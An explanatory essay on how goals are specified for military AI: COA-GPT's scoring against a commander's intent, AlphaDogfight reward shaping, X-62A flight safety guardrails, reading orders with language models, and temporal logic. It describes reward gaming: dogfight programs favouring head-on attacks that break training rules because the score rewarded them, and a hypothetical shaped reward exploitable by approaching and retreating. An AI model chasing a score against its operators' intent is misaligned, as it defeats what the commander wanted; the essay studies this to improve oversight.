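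This was the old StarCraft II reward from 2021, and it matches neither the original order nor the prompt.

| | TigerClaw order, as Narayanan and colleagues summarize it | Prompt given to COA-GPT | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross the river | Yes | Yes | +10 per unit |
| Destroy the enemy | Yes | Yes | +10 per unit |
| Seize Lion | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Let the division pass east | Yes | No | Nothing |
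| Limit friendly losses | Not mentioned | A general request to balance cost and risk against advantage | −10 per unit |

A plan could get every unit across, destroy the whole enemy force, stop short of Lion East and receive the maximum score. The paper says that COA-GPT's plans align with the commander's intent. Its evidence is that the model followed two comments and that the old score went up, but no commander judged whether the plans were what they wanted.

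Better checks would have taken little effort. The simulator could have recorded whether friendly units held Lion East at the end, and officers who knew the operation's purpose could have ranked the plans without seeing the scores. In 2021 the laboratory planned to add rewards based on the commander's intent in TigerClaw's orders, such as rewards for keeping units together as teams, but the 2024 score includes none of them. Writing such rewards by hand is laborious, and other researchers have tried to extract goals from orders automatically.

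The enemy was also easy to plan against. It moved to fixed positions at the main crossings and sent its aviation unit around a fixed patrol route, and the prompt included its exact starting positions. A high score against this opponent is weak evidence of how well a plan would work against an enemy that reacts. Goecks and Waytowich hoped that future simulators would include such an enemy.

### Drawing on the map

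In July 2026, the laboratory took COA-GPT to the real Fort Irwin for Project Convergence Capstone 6. *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (Borgeson, 2026) describes the event as the Army's premier experiment for testing new technology with the other services and allies. By then COA-GPT had become a testbed with components that researchers could swap. They had developed it through regular experiments with soldiers.

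Its manager, Amar Marathe, called communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). It is harder when the intent must reach many soldiers and systems in different places. The laboratory worked with the company Hyssos Tech to add an interface that lets leaders at several levels of command direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map.

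Drawing on a map should help prevent some misunderstandings. A line shows which bridge the commander means, and a shaded area can mark somewhere to keep out of, which is a simple way to state an antigoal. But an arrow can't show how many vehicles the commander would trade for an hour, and it prescribes a route without giving the reason for it. The commander still has to write the purpose in words, and the 2024 prompt did not include the purpose.

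The Army's account of the trial gives no results, so it is unclear whether drawing reduced misunderstandings or how often the plans matched what the leaders meant. The Air Force has been running its own tests of AI-generated battle plans. The Army is putting AI into command posts before the research is finished. On 29 July, as Capstone 6 ended, it announced that its new command system was ready to expand across the force. The system lets every level, from individual soldier to corps, run AI applications, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

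## AI dogfighting: from AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

The Army trained its simulated commanders with reinforcement learning and never let them command real troops. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the same method to teach programs to fly fighter jets, and in December 2022 such programs began flying a real F-16 with people on board. The work had started with a simulated contest that left out the safety rules human pilots train under, so engineers had to add those rules before the programs could fly a real aircraft.

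### How the contest kept score

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether a program could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Eight teams entered, including Lockheed Martin and a small company called Heron Systems. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, in which two F-16s fought for up to five minutes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's entry and gives the scoring rules.

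Neither aircraft fired a gun. Each did damage by keeping the other inside a cone, 2 degrees wide, that stretched forward from its nose. If the opponent was d feet away, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3000,

and zero at any other distance. A shot from 2,000 feet therefore did 0.4 points of damage a second, and one from 500 feet did a full point. An aircraft lost when it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck. If time ran out, the fight was a draw.

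The formula depends on the distance to the opponent but not on the direction of the attack. Fighter pilots traditionally try to get behind an enemy, where they can shoot without being shot at, but this can take a lot of manoeuvring. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour. They take 1.4 seconds to go from 3,000 feet apart to 500, and a program that aims perfectly throughout does 0.71 points of damage. A program sitting 1,000 feet behind its opponent does the same damage in 0.9 seconds, but it must first get into that position. In a head-on pass the opponent can do just as much damage, so the tactic suits whichever program aims better.

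### Why developers add rewards

A program that starts by moving the controls at random will almost never point its jet's nose within a degree of another jet less than 3,000 feet away. Almost all of its attempts therefore score zero, which gives it very little to learn from.

Developers usually get round this with reward shaping, which adds smaller, more frequent rewards for actions that should help the program win, such as turning towards the enemy. The program gets these rewards whether or not it wins. If it gains a point for every hundred feet it closes and loses none for backing off, it can score very well by approaching and retreating for the whole fight. Subtracting points for retreating would fix that loophole, but a developer has to notice it first.

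*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White et al., 2022), APL's account of the contest, warns that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. It adds that shaping can keep a program from finding the best strategy, because the developer has already written part of the solution. APL's own programs relied more on practice, learning easier tasks first and fighting older copies of themselves.

### Behind the enemy or head-on

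Lockheed Martin shaped its rewards heavily. Its entry contained three policies, which are learned rules for moving the controls, and a fourth program that chose, ten times a second, which policy controlled the aircraft. Each policy had its own reward function.

The "control zone" policy was meant to get behind the enemy and stay there, and fighter pilots helped Lockheed design its rewards. One of them, the position term, depends on two angles, each divided by 180 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The first, t, measures how far the program's nose points away from the opponent, with 0 meaning straight at it. The second, a, measures how far the program is from the opponent's tail, with 0 meaning directly behind and 1 directly in front. The term is

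r = (t − 2) × S(a) − t + 1,

where S(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−18(a − 0.5))).

S is a smooth switch that is almost 0 when the program is well behind the opponent and almost 1 when it is well in front. When the program's nose is on the target, t is 0 and the term reduces to 1 − 2S(a), which is about +1 from directly behind, 0 from the side and about −1 head-on.

When the program's aircraft is directly in front of the opponent, S is about 1 and the two t's cancel, which leaves −1 whichever way the aircraft's nose points. This term therefore gives a program about to shoot an enemy head-on the same low score as one with an enemy on its tail.

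Lockheed's other two policies, the "shooters", had a different term in its place:

r = −t^(4/9).

This is 0 whenever the nose points at the target. It doesn't depend on the opponent's heading, so it is the same for a shot from behind as for one from the front.

All three policies also had gunnery terms. At 1,500 feet, the control zone policy and the more cautious shooter each gained about 3 points for having the opponent in their cone and lost about 3 for being in the opponent's. Adding these to the position terms gives the following totals.

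| Situation at 1,500 feet | Control zone policy | Cautious shooter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behind the opponent and aiming at it | +4 | +3 |
| Head-on, with only this program on target | +2 | +3 |
| Head-on, with both programs on target | −1 | 0 |

Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on. For the shooter, a head-on attack is as good as an attack from behind whenever the opponent's aim is off, and the shooter loses nothing by it when both programs aim accurately.

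The table follows Lockheed's descriptions of the gunnery terms rather than the printed formulas, which appear to contain two sign errors. With the printed values, two minus signs cancel, so a program gains points for being in the enemy's sights. Another term, meant to penalize flying too close behind the opponent, instead penalizes staying more than about 800 feet back. Programs trained with these formulas would probably have fought badly, so the errors are probably only in the paper. The same errors in the software would have been serious, but testing the formulas on a couple of simple situations is enough to find them.

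The shaped rewards also differed from the contest's score, apparently because Lockheed had decided that some good shots weren't worth pursuing. Contest damage at 1,500 feet was three times the damage at 2,500, but the cautious shooter earned the same reward at both distances. At 600 feet, where the contest gave nearly its maximum damage, both shooters earned almost nothing for having the opponent in the cone.

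For the program that chose between policies, Lockheed used rewards closer to the contest's formula, plus small shaping penalties for pointing away from the opponent and flying low. One version without those penalties won 150 of 300 test fights. Two later versions, with the same three policies and the penalties restored, won 179 and 184. All three lost about 60, so the version without penalties mostly had more draws, not more losses. The later versions trained from a somewhat different mix of starting positions, which may account for part of the gap.

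### Watching the playbacks

Because a win rate doesn't show how a program wins, Lockheed's team had experts, including a former pilot, watch playbacks of a few fights for each policy. The team then revised the rewards and repeated the process until it was satisfied. Fully training one of these policies could take a month, so testing a new reward was slow.

The team also learned from results against particular opponents. If one opponent often drove the program into the hard deck, the team knew it needed a policy that fought better at low altitude.

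This approach was sensible, and the experts could recognize bad flying that no reward term described. But they could easily miss a rare fault by watching only a few playbacks, and Pope and colleagues don't describe any structured review of replays like those other researchers have tried.

The team also found that identical programs behaved differently on different computer chips. The outputs differed by about a millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. The program issued 50 commands a second, so these differences built up, and it lost some fights on one computer that it would have won on another. Lockheed fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Without the fix, an expert could have approved a playback from the training computer, only for the program to fly differently at the contest.

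### Five fights to nil

In the August 2020 final, Heron's program beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

Heron's program relied on accurate shots from the front. Benjamin Bell, its lead developer, said in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that it flew more smoothly because it sent about ten commands a second, while many rivals seemed to send 50. In the head-on passes against Lockheed, both programs did damage, but whenever Lockheed's aim drifted off target for a fraction of a second, only Heron's did.

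The contest favoured the programs in several ways. They knew exactly where both aircraft were at every moment, which no real sensor can provide. Banger sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset, which removed the physical sensations of flight but also spared the pilot the strain of hard turns. Nobody had to decide when to fire, and Heron's developers were glad of that because their program would have had very little data to learn from.

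Unlike the programs, Banger was allowed to learn between fights. In the last fight, the pilot took the battle down towards the hard deck. This was a good idea, because earlier versions of Heron's program had gone through the deck in almost half of their defensive situations. But Heron had spent the months before the final fixing that fault, and although Banger lasted longer this time, the program won again.

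### A dangerous habit or a useful tactic

American fighter pilots train under rules meant to prevent collisions. They may not pass within 500 feet of each other, and they may not take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, where 180 is head-on. The simulation included neither rule. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA program behind the contest, said both aircraft routinely violated these limits.

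Banger was therefore also breaking the rules, but thought that years of obeying them had made a difference. A human pilot may hesitate to fly at something they might hit, or to take a head-on shot, and the program could exploit that hesitation.

One reading is that the programs had learned a dangerous habit. The contest was a first step towards Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA program that aimed to make pilots trust AI enough to fly with it. An AI partner that charges at other aircraft would endanger people in every exercise, and pilots would have good reason to refuse it. The scoring encouraged this habit, because damage was highest at exactly 500 feet, the edge of the forbidden zone, and the published rules include no penalty for a collision.

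But Banger also said that the training limits wouldn't apply in a real war, and would "love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy". The risk of such a shot may be even easier to accept if the aircraft has no pilot.

I don't think these readings conflict, because they concern different missions. The programs did what the score rewarded, so there was no execution error. Whether there was a specification error depends on whether the commander wants a training partner or a weapon, and the score was written for neither. Even for war, the contest probably made head-on attacks look better than they are, because a program with perfect information and no penalty for collisions can fly straight at an enemy with far less risk than a real aircraft can. A commander who wanted the tactic would need it tested with imperfect sensors and a penalty for collisions.

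A commander who didn't want head-on attacks would need a constraint, not just a penalty. Lockheed's control zone policy lost a point for being head-on, but it still came out 2 points ahead if it had the opponent in its sights and the opponent's aim was off. A larger penalty might make the program avoid fighting. The Army's researchers also found it hard to set a penalty that was large enough without being too large.

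### Rules for a real aircraft

The real flights used the X-62A (VISTA), a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft and to carry AI software. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), AI programs from four developers first flew it in December 2022, with simulated enemies and weapons. DARPA had planned to use smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage, which saved at least a year. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

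The programs had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. But those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", as Hefron explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In a simulator without structural limits, a program can learn to turn so hard that it would damage a real F-16's structure, so the team added limits before the live flights.

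Johns Hopkins APL wrote the software that connects the AI programs to the aircraft, built training rules and safety protocols into the system, and checked them before flights. The team also trained and tested the programs on avoiding collisions and keeping a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

Training a program to follow a safety rule is weaker than enforcing the rule from outside, because the trained program can still break it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study of a neural network meant to fly close to another aircraft, calls rules used only in training "soft" safety constraints. One of them requires the following aircraft, when it is within 500 feet, to keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail.

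Separate software can stop an aircraft from breaking its flight limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew one such system on the X-62A and describe it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. It continually calculates what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a recovery manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. If the recovery would stay well inside every limit, the software passes the pilot's commands through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, it blends in more of the recovery manoeuvre, and it takes over completely if necessary.

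Singletary and colleagues tested this in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, on the force of turns and on where the aircraft could go. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the software enforced all of them. It can treat an AI's commands in the same way. This makes it useful for programs that nobody fully understands, because an engineer can check the limit without predicting what the AI will do. However, engineers must write each limit as a calculation on the aircraft's position and motion. An altitude floor is easy to write that way. The 500-foot rule also requires knowing where the other aircraft is, and "fly the way a trustworthy wingman would" is even harder to write as a calculation.

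### Building up to a dogfight

The team began flying the AI programs only after they were routinely safe in simulation. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks and ended with nose-to-nose engagements. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

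Sources disagree about how many test flights preceded the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began. Kohler counts 21 in total, and Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) dates them from December 2022 to September 2023, which would include the dogfights. Kohler's count seems more likely, since Kohler writes for the Air Force wing that did the testing.

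Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It could load changes while the aircraft was waiting to take off, and pilots could switch between versions of a program in the air. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised the software within a day. This let the team fix faults quickly but left little time to find new ones. A small change can alter how a program flies even in situations that earlier tests had covered. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, pointed out that there was no established way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

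### What the Air Force has disclosed

Valpiani told reporters that trusting the AI meant both that it achieved the aim of the dogfight and that it complied with the norms pilots fly by. The public knows more about its compliance than about whether it achieved the aim. The Debrief quotes him as saying there were "no violations of the training rules" during the tests.

This claim comes from the people who ran the project, but it is fairly believable because distances and angles are easy to record. It is weaker evidence about how the AI programs behave near the limits. If the closest pass was at 2,000 feet, the jets stayed at least four times as far apart as the 500-foot rule requires, so the dogfights barely tested that rule. They may have tested the 135-degree limit on gunshots much harder, since some engagements were nose-to-nose, but the Air Force has not released those details.

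It has also kept the number of wins and losses secret. The nearest thing to a public result is a remark from December 2023 by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. Kendall had just heard from DARPA about its tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters. He said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test" and attributed this to faster reactions. It is unclear whether Kendall meant the real flights or simulations.

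The winning tactic in 2020 was the head-on gunshot, which the training rules restrict. If the AI programs still won under the rules, a commander would give up little by enforcing them. If they won much less often, the Air Force would have to decide how much performance to give up for safety, and whether to lift the rules in wartime. Nobody outside the project can tell which is true. Valpiani said that some of the AI's behaviour differed from what the team expected, but gave no examples.

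In May 2024, Kendall flew in the X-62A while AI controlled it. Having a senior official on board showed strong confidence in the system, but one flight provides little evidence about rare faults.

### New tests in 2025 and 2026

The early X-62A tests left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat among the things the X-62A did not yet handle.

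The Air Force began to fill the first gap in April 2026. In a test series called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that tracked a real T-38 jet, and an AI program used the data to fly into position to intercept it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. This is real progress, because perfect information had been one of the programs' biggest advantages in 2020. But the announcement doesn't define a successful intercept, and intercepting a target is simpler than fighting an enemy who shoots back.

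A second series that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to setting goals. Its tests included safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its users have set, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. With such rules, a commander might be able to allow head-on shots in war and forbid them in training without retraining the program. The Air Force has not published how well the rules worked or which limits it tried. It plans to give the X-62A a new radar next, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

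Researchers still shape rewards much as Lockheed did. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), a program earns 1,000 points for a win and loses 1,000 for a defeat. At every step, it also earns points for holding a good position and loses some when a missile is coming at it. After weighting, a win is worth 300 points and each point for position is worth 0.4. If a program could earn a full point for position at every step, 750 steps of good positioning would be worth as much as a win, which could be a problem if fights last long enough.

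In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for a kill rises the more the program attacks from behind, a preference that Lockheed left out of its shooters. This too is a preference rather than a rule, because head-on kills earn less but are not forbidden.

Newer tools make it easier to trace a behaviour to the part of the reward that causes it. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for combat at longer ranges, calculates each term of the reward separately and lets developers plot it. If a program keeps charging at its enemies, developers can see which term rewards the charging, set that term's weight to zero and train the program again. Someone still has to watch the program fly and decide that the charging is a problem.

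## Turning a commander's written intent into goals a computer can score

Lockheed Martin's engineers could spend a month testing a new reward for a dogfight, but an army staff that has to attack the next morning doesn't have that long. If the staff wants a computer to compare hundreds of plans overnight, someone has to turn the commander's intent into a score by the evening, which for now means programming it by hand.

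Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, tested whether software could do this instead. They expect future AI systems to generate many courses of action and try each one in a simulated war game. Which plan comes out best then depends on what the commander wants. Their tool takes an intent that the commander has written freely and works in three steps:

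1. It uses the language and grammar of the text to find the relevant information.
2. It shows the commander a visual version of its reading, as a back brief.
3. It builds a measure of effectiveness from the intent, which a computer can calculate for any plan.

An older approach was to change how commanders write. *Using a Command and Control Language to Simulate Operations*, by Borgers, Spaans and colleagues, describes passing intent to simulated units in a formal command language, because people interpret a great deal that software agents could not. A formal language removes much of the ambiguity, but someone on the staff has to learn it and translate every order into it.

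### Two sentences, translated

Suppose a commander writes:

*A Company takes the bridge by dawn so that the brigade can cross, while B Company attacks the enemy on the ridge to keep them from interfering. The bridge must still be able to carry tanks.*

A simple program might translate it like this.

| Words in the intent | Translation |
| --- | --- |
| "A Company takes the bridge by dawn" | Goal: A Company holds the bridge at dawn |
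| "B Company attacks the enemy on the ridge" | Goal: destroy the enemy on the ridge |
| "must still be able to carry tanks" | Constraint: reject any plan that leaves the bridge too weak for a tank |
| "so that the brigade can cross" | None |
| "to keep them from interfering" | None |

With two goals and no stated priority, the obvious measure gives each half the weight:

M = 0.5h + 0.5e,

where h is 1 if A Company holds the bridge at dawn and 0 if it doesn't, and e is the share of the enemy on the ridge that B Company destroys.

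In one plan, B Company storms the ridge and destroys 80% of the enemy, but the survivors move to where they can fire on the bridge. A Company holds the bridge, but nothing can cross it. In a second plan, B Company fires from a distance and destroys only 10% of the enemy, but pins the rest on the ridge until the brigade is over the river.

| | h | e | M | Does the brigade cross? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
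| Storm the ridge | 1 | 0.8 | **0.90** | No |
| Pin the enemy down | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | Yes |

The measure leaves out both of the commander's statements of purpose, so it gives the higher score to the plan that fails. A better measure would be the share of the brigade that gets across the river by a certain time. It would need no separate term for B Company's attack, which matters only through its effect on the crossing. But the commander set a deadline only for taking the bridge, so someone would have to choose one for the crossing. The simulator would also have to continue past the fight for the bridge and model the crossing.

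Other priorities are missing from the text itself. The two sentences give no reason to use equal weights. They also don't mention losses, so a plan that loses all of B Company can score as well as one that loses no one. A program has to assume these priorities, request them or leave them open.

### An attack that doesn't have to win

The developers of CADET, a US Army planning tool that dates from 1996, ran into the same problem with supporting attacks. As Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) explain in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, a supporting attack is generally too weak to destroy or even defeat the enemy in front of it, but it can still achieve its purpose, which is to make the main attack succeed.

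CADET already had a "bypass criterion", which let a unit break off once it had worn the enemy down to a certain level. But this still measured the attack by the enemy's losses, so the developers began to include the intent in the task. Artillery could fire to suppress, defeat or destroy the enemy, or to mask a movement. A ground unit could "attack to attrit", wearing the enemy down without trying to remove it completely. The choice changed CADET's estimates of how long the attack would last, and so how many soldiers each side would lose.

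This is a list of purposes to choose from, and it works when the commander's purpose is on the list. B Company's task would need an entry such as "keep the enemy where they are until the brigade has crossed". A designer could write that condition in temporal logic, but would have to know that commanders wanted it.

CADET also left the translation to its user. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports that a planner entered the commander's sketch and statement through an interface, which turned them into 2 to 20 high-level tasks. CADET then worked out as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds, and the planner corrected the result. The same job normally took three or four staff officers two to eight hours.

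Even this formal input could be ambiguous. If a user told the program that two attacks should start at the same time, the start could mean when each unit set off, entered the area or first fired. CADET's users mostly cared about the first contact with the enemy. The developers gave each kind of task its own starting point. Seizing an area began with the first movement inside it, and an order to close with and engage the enemy began with the first attack on a target. Ground and colleagues expected officers from other armies to mean something else by the same words, and wanted users to be able to change the definitions in the field.

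### How much of a strategy is in the text

To measure how well a program understands an intent, researchers need a correct reading to compare with the program's. Schadd and colleagues proposed a new numerical measure of understanding. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, got correct readings by asking the people who wrote the strategies what they had meant.

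They used a version of the board game Risk, in which players fight over a map of 21 countries. Each participant saw where two opponents had put their troops, then placed 14 of their own. Participants rated six goals, such as "keep our troops close together" and "maximize battles", from −100 to 100. They then added up to eight constraints by filling in templates such as "I must have troops on (continent)". Finally, they described the strategy in their own words, averaging about 100 words. The researchers collected 1,053 of these examples from 230 people.

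They trained a language model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to recover the goals and constraints from the description and the troop positions. For goals, it had to pick the correct one of five equal ranges between −100 and 100. They then tested their model, 114 people recruited online, and GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) on 30 strategies their model had not seen.

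| | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model beat the people by a clear margin, but its scores are low. Picking ranges at random would get 1.2 goals right. The constraint scores are probably inflated for both the model and the people, because players gave only 5.6 constraints on average and the scoring seems to count a correctly predicted blank as right. If so, a program that always predicted no constraints would get about 2.4 out of 8.

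Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that goals were harder because people use the scale differently. One player may score a goal 60 where another with the same priorities would score it 90, and a reader can't tell from the description which kind of player wrote it. The missing weights in the bridge example pose the same problem. The trained model may have done better than the people partly because it had seen about a thousand examples of how players' words match their numbers, while each person had seen one. The experiment suggests that a stranger, human or machine, can't reliably recover an author's priorities from a paragraph. It doesn't show that software reads intent better than a military staff would, because a staff officer who knows the commander has an advantage more like the model's.

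Real orders would probably be harder to translate. The players chose their goals and constraints before they wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have drawn their wording towards the list. The researchers also edited some answers where the description and the list disagreed. A commander writes without such a list and may have a purpose it leaves out. The Risk list had no entry for why a player wanted troops in a particular place. Tambwekar and colleagues did not train a program to play by the translated goals, so it is unclear how much the translation errors would have harmed its play.

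### What platoon commanders can check

If the text doesn't contain enough information, the commander has to supply the rest, which the Dutch tool's back brief lets them do. Schadd and colleagues tried the tool with platoon commanders from the 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were pleasantly surprised by how much it could interpret, and they appreciated being able to check the results.

A qualitative test like this is a good way to learn, before building anything bigger, whether officers understand the display, what they expected to see on it and whether they would use it when short of time. But it can't establish how often the tool gets an intent wrong. A tool that reads ten intents without a mistake could still have a true error rate of 26%, because a tool with that error rate would get ten in a row right about one time in twenty. The officers may also have been pleasantly surprised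 because they didn't expect much.

Even if officers like a back brief, they may not catch errors with it. A more direct test would be to plant mistakes in some of the back briefs, for example by swapping the main attack with the supporting one, and count how many the officers notice.

The Dutch tool's developers call its picture of the commander's intent a back brief, but it is closer to a confirmation briefing. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *"New" Challenges for Future C2*. In a confirmation briefing, US Army subordinates restate the mission, the commander's intent, their tasks and the end state. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including routes, risks and timings.

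A confirmation briefing would not have exposed the fault in the bridge example, which was in the measure used to score the plans. The screen could correctly show A Company taking the bridge, B Company attacking the ridge and a bridge fit for tanks, and the commander would have no reason to object. Few commanders would spot the fault in the formula, but any of them would spot it if the tool displayed the two plans with storming the ridge ranked higher. A machine back brief should therefore probably include a few plans, ranked by the measure, as well as the tool's interpretation of the intent.

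### Handing the job to newer language models

Designers now propose to use large language models to read orders. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean design in which a model extracts the assigned tasks and the intent of the next two commanders up (for a brigade, the division and corps commanders) from the higher headquarters' order. The model also works out the purpose of the operation and any tasks the order implies. Other AI programs then generate plans, test them in a war game and compare them by probability of success, expected damage and reliability. Park, Shim and Kim think reading the order demands more precision than any other stage, because a mistake there spoils the plans that follow.

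In their illustration, the purpose of an operation is to ensure that follow-on forces can manoeuvre, and the end state is "enemy neutralized within the operational area". A unit could achieve the purpose by keeping one route open and leaving much of the enemy alone. Before the system can calculate a probability of success, somebody has to decide whether success means achieving the purpose or the end state. If they choose the end state, the system will favour plans that pursue enemy forces even when those forces aren't blocking anyone's movement.

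This design is a proposal, but there is good evidence on how well current models read orders. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models ten to twelve planning documents for each of ten invented crises. The models had to write a mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require before it considers any plans. Military planners wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items to judge the results. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 62% of them.

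Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the pass rates depended heavily on what the model had to find.

| What the model had to state | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| Constraints and restraints | 72% |
| Mission and intent of higher headquarters | 66% |
| Anything stated in a single document | 58% |
| Anything that required combining several facts | 49% |
| Judgments that no document stated | 33% |

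The models are fairly good at finding a written intent but much worse at working out what follows from it. In one scenario, the United States protects civilians in Cuba from their government. One item is whether the analysis explains how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's vulnerabilities in one section and called for publishing evidence of the killings in another, but never connected the two. The simple program in the bridge example made a similar mistake when it kept both attacks but lost the reason for one.

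About 60% of the failures on required items were omissions. A back brief is less likely to catch these, because a commander will notice a wrong statement more easily than a missing one. The 3,000-word limit cut off many of the analyses and may have caused some of the omissions. Removing it raised GPT-6 Astra's score from about 0.49 to 0.56 out of 1. Giving models more time to reason made little consistent difference.

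It is hard to tell how a human staff would compare, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no analyses written by people. Each would have taken a planning team a week or more. A language model did the grading and agreed with the majority of four qualified planners 78% of the time, which is respectable given that the planners often disagreed with one another. That disagreement also limits how precise any score for understanding an order can be.

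Other recent work measures how well plans perform but doesn't test whether the system interpreted the intent correctly. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language-model agents that turns a commander's intent into timed actions for bombers and fighters. In simulations with an enemy that reacted, its plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro. As with COA-GPT, the researchers chose the measure of success, which here was destroying the enemy's core target, whatever the commander had written. If a commander wanted an attack only to distract the enemy, the plan would still be scored on whether it destroyed the target.

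*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a paper on spacecraft, has a better way to test the reading itself. It starts with a mission specification and generates the operator's command from it without using a language model, so the specification shows exactly what a correct reading contains. Its parser also leaves a field blank if the command doesn't fill it, so that the system doesn't settle part of the mission too early. Military tools could do the same. For the bridge order, the back brief would show blanks beside "deadline for the crossing" and "acceptable losses", and the commander could fill them in before the computer compared any plans.

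## Checking goals written in formal logic: a capture-the-flag experiment

After filling in the gaps in a machine's interpretation of an order, a commander still has to approve the goal the machine will plan with. To avoid the ambiguity of English, many engineers write missions for robots and drones in temporal logic, a formal language for describing order and timing. A formula such as "always stay at least two squares from an enemy, and eventually reach the flag" has exactly one meaning, and software can check a plan against it. Someone still has to check that the formula matches the intended goal, and experiments suggest that most people do this badly.

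### Always, eventually and until

A temporal logic formula combines statements that are true or false at any given moment, such as "the robot is on the flag's square", with operators that specify when those statements must be true. Signal temporal logic is a version that also handles measured quantities such as speed and distance, and each of its operators has a time window.

| Operator | Written | True if |
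| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | G[0,30] p | p is true at every moment from 0 to 30 |
| Eventually | F[0,30] p | p is true at one or more moments from 0 to 30 |
| Until | p U[0,30] q | q becomes true at some moment from 0 to 30, and p is true up to then |

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a very common combination called reach-avoid, in which a vehicle must eventually reach a target and always stay safe on the way.

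In the logic, "until" doesn't quite match its English meaning. A company ordered not to cross until the guns are silent has obeyed if the guns never stop and it waits all day. The matching formula would be false in that case, because it requires the guns to fall silent at some point.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways software can use a formula. A model checker examines every behaviour that a mathematical model of the system allows, and either confirms that they all satisfy the formula or returns one that doesn't. Synthesis starts from the formula and produces a strategy that always satisfies it, or evidence that no strategy can. Ordinary testing can't give such a guarantee, because the tests may miss a case that violates the formula.

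Both guarantees apply to the model, so they can fail if the real robot behaves differently. They also depend on the formula correctly expressing the intended goal. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project to prove that a drone's control system followed the British Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. The researchers translated just three passages into temporal logic, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. If they had mistranslated one, the software would have proved that the drone obeyed a different rule.

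### A formula that looks right

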